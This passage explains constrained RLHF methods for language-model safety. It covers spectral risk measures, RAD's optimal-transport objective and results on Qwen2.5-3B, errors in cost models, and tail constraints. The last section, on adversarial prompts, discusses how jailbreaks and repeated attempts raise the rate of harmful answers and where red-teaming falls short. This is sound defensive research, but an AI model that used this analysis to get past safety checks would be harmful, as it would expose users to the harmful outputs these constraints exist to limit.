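RAD multiplies each quantile gap by a weight w(u) to make the tail count for more. The same weights define a *spectral risk measure*, a weighted average of a distribution's quantiles, ∫ w(u) · q(u) du, where w never falls as u rises and integrates to 1. Equal weights give the mean, and a weight of 1/ε on the worst ε fraction, with 0 elsewhere, gives CVaR. Between these two cases, the weight can rise gradually. A weight of 2u gives the worst tenth of responses 19% of the total weight, and 3u² gives it 27%.

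The fall in the corresponding risk measure equals the weighted improvements minus the weighted deteriorations. The constraint therefore lowers that measure by at least κ if no quantile with a positive weight gets worse. With CVaR weights, the example above would fail the constraint, because the only gap with a positive weight is negative.

Putting all the weight on the single level 1−ε turns the condition into an ordinary quantile constraint, q(1−ε) ≤ q_ref(1−ε) − κ, so improvements at other levels cannot offset a violation at this one. This weighting does not give a spectral risk measure, because the weight falls back to 0 above 1−ε. In the experiments, RAD used a bell curve to spread the weight over neighbouring levels, which again allows some offsetting.

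#### The optimal-transport objective

RAD computes the sum of gaps by solving an *optimal transport* problem, which means matching the values of one distribution with those of another so that a function of each pair has the smallest possible average. Here the function is max(y − x, 0), where x is a policy cost and y is a reference cost, and matching the costs in order of size minimizes its average. For policy costs of −8, −2 and 5 and reference costs of −4, 0 and 9, the matched pairs give 4, 2 and 4, and their average of about 3.3 is the sum of the quantile gaps.

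An added entropy term matches each cost with several partners, which makes the objective differentiable. *Sinkhorn iterations* find the plan by alternately rescaling the rows and columns of the table of matches until both have the right totals.

RAD's policy gradient gives each response a bonus for every quantile that its cost is at or below. As printed, the gradient leaves out the density, as TQPO's does. But RAD combines many quantiles with different densities, so the omission also changes the gradient's direction and weakens the pressure on the tail, where the density is low. With equal weights, the bonus depends only on a response's rank, so the most harmful response in a batch gets the same bonus whether its cost is 20 or 200.

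#### RAD's results

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with seven weightings and three seeds each, using ε = 0.1 for the quantile and CVaR versions. For comparison, they gave Safe RLHF a mean limit of −10, since the reference model's mean was about 0. The last column shows how often GPT-4o-mini judged RAD's answer to be less harmful than, as harmful as, or more harmful than Safe RLHF's on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training.

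| Method | Safe, by cost model | Less harmful / equal / more harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 55% | – |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38 / 22 / 40% |
| RAD, quantile | 88% | 40 / 29 / 32% |
| RAD, CVaR | 97% | 29 / 47 / 25% |
| RAD, linear | 94% | 34 / 37 / 29% |
| RAD, power (3u²) | 96% | 30 / 49 / 21% |
| RAD, exponential | 96% | 28 / 52 / 20% |
| RAD, Wang | 96% | 25 / 50 / 26% |

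Chittepu and colleagues conclude that RAD consistently produces more safe responses, but the version with equal weights and the version with a single quantile did not. The single-quantile version also varied most between seeds, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Its target was to lower the 0.9-quantile by 10, which doesn't require bringing that quantile below 0.

The CVaR version had the highest safe share, but it earned less reward than Safe RLHF, as did the quantile and linear versions. The power and exponential versions look like the best compromise, since they earned comparable reward and did clearly better on HarmBench. As with HC-RLHF, the baseline used a different policy gradient method, so the constraint may not explain the whole difference.

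Some of the same researchers later returned to limiting the mean cost. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) leaves the language model unchanged, samples several responses from it, and chooses the one with the highest reward minus λ times cost. A practical reason to keep the mean limit is that it needs only a single λ, found by binary search on a small set of prompts.

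### Limits on stored answers and on each prompt's tail

Further training for a new task can weaken a language model's safety. To limit this, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, keep a set of prompts with safe answers and measure how far training lowers the log-probability of each answer. They constrain training so that the log-probability drops by more than 0.1 for at most 5% of the answers.

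Because this share jumps as answers cross the threshold, they replace it with a smooth upper bound. At their settings, the bound equals ten times the average loss, with gains counted as 0. The constraint therefore requires this average to be at most 0.005, or 0.05 · 0.1, which is the εd rule from Markov's inequality. It is valid but conservative, and unlike a constraint on a mean that includes gains, it doesn't let gains on some answers offset losses on others. They report that the method outperformed existing defences on three models of 4 to 9 billion parameters, even when half of the training examples were harmful. However, the limit applies to the probability of stored answers, not to the harm in what the model writes.

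Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, instead train a model to improve the worst ε fraction of its responses to each prompt. The user can choose ε when running the model, but an operator should set it for them, since an attacker would choose the least cautious value.

Their objective averages the tail results over prompts, so it can miss a few prompts that always lead to harm. In the earlier example with 5% dangerous requests, all responses to a given prompt have the same cost, so the worst responses to each prompt have the same cost as the average ones, and averaging over prompts gives −8.5 again. A constraint on the tail must therefore specify whether the tail covers responses to one prompt or all prompts and responses together.

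### Errors in the cost model

In Safety Gym, the simulator can compute whether the robot is in a hazard, but for a language model, another network estimates the cost. Dai and colleagues' cost models classified 85 to 96% of test responses correctly as safe or harmful, and ranked pairs by harm correctly in 70 to 76% of cases. Even the crowdworkers agreed with one another on safety only about two thirds of the time. A classifier that is wrong in 10% of cases can't by itself establish a violation probability of 1%.

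Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that ranking distorts the scores. When training compares two harmless responses, it pushes up the score of the slightly less harmless one, possibly above 0. A prompt with k responses has k(k−1)/2 pairs but only k safety labels, so the rankings can outweigh the labels. They also found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacted to keywords. For example, when an answer told a novelist to call a locksmith because picking a lock without tools is unrealistic, the model classified the answer as unsafe.

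They train their own cost model on safety labels alone and report about 92% agreement with human judgments. They acknowledge that their penalty still applies to the mean cost, so low-cost responses can offset high-cost ones.

The cost model in HC-RLHF learns only from rankings. Adding the same number to every score for a prompt leaves the rankings unchanged, so the training data doesn't determine where zero lies. HC-RLHF's figures of 97 to 99% safe responses depend on that arbitrary zero point.

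The cost model's errors probably matter most in the tail, where training examples are scarce and optimisation favours harmful responses that the model misses. Direct evidence for this is limited. In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), simulated human toxicity scores had a heavier tail than machine scores for the same Llama 2 responses, but the simulated scores came from another classifier, not from people.

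One reason to limit the violation probability rather than CVaR is that the cost model then only has to put each response on the correct side of 0. With either constraint, people should check a random sample of the responses that the final cost model passes. If they check 299 and find none harmful, then at most 1% of passed responses are harmful, at 95% confidence. To bound the harmful share of all responses, the evaluator has to add this 1% to the bound on the share that the cost model flags. If that bound is also 1% at 95% confidence, the total is 2% at 90% confidence.

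### Prompts chosen by adversaries

A quantile over all responses depends on how often each kind of prompt occurs. Suppose a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, produces a harmful answer half the time. If it makes up 0.1% of test prompts, it adds 0.05 percentage points to the violation probability. If it spreads online and grows to 10% of traffic, it adds 5 points, even though the model hasn't changed. Chittepu and colleagues note that HC-RLHF's guarantee assumes the same distribution of prompts in training and use.

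An evaluator can reduce this dependence by testing each category of prompt separately. If the violation probability is at most 1% in every category, it is at most 1% for any mixture of them, provided that the prompts tested in each category stay representative. An attacker will look for the exceptions, including kinds of prompt that nobody tested. Red-teaming can find some of these, but like adaptive stress testing, it doesn't estimate the probability of a violation.

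Attackers can also repeat a prompt. If it produces a harmful answer 1% of the time, the probability of at least one harmful answer in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. For information that does harm once released, an episode should therefore include every response a user can obtain, including those from retries and long conversations, whereas Safe RLHF covers only single exchanges.

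A limit on every response would not depend on the mix of prompts. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) aims for such a limit by controlling the model's output as it is generated. But even if a limit on a learned score holds for every response, it still permits any harm that the score does not measure.
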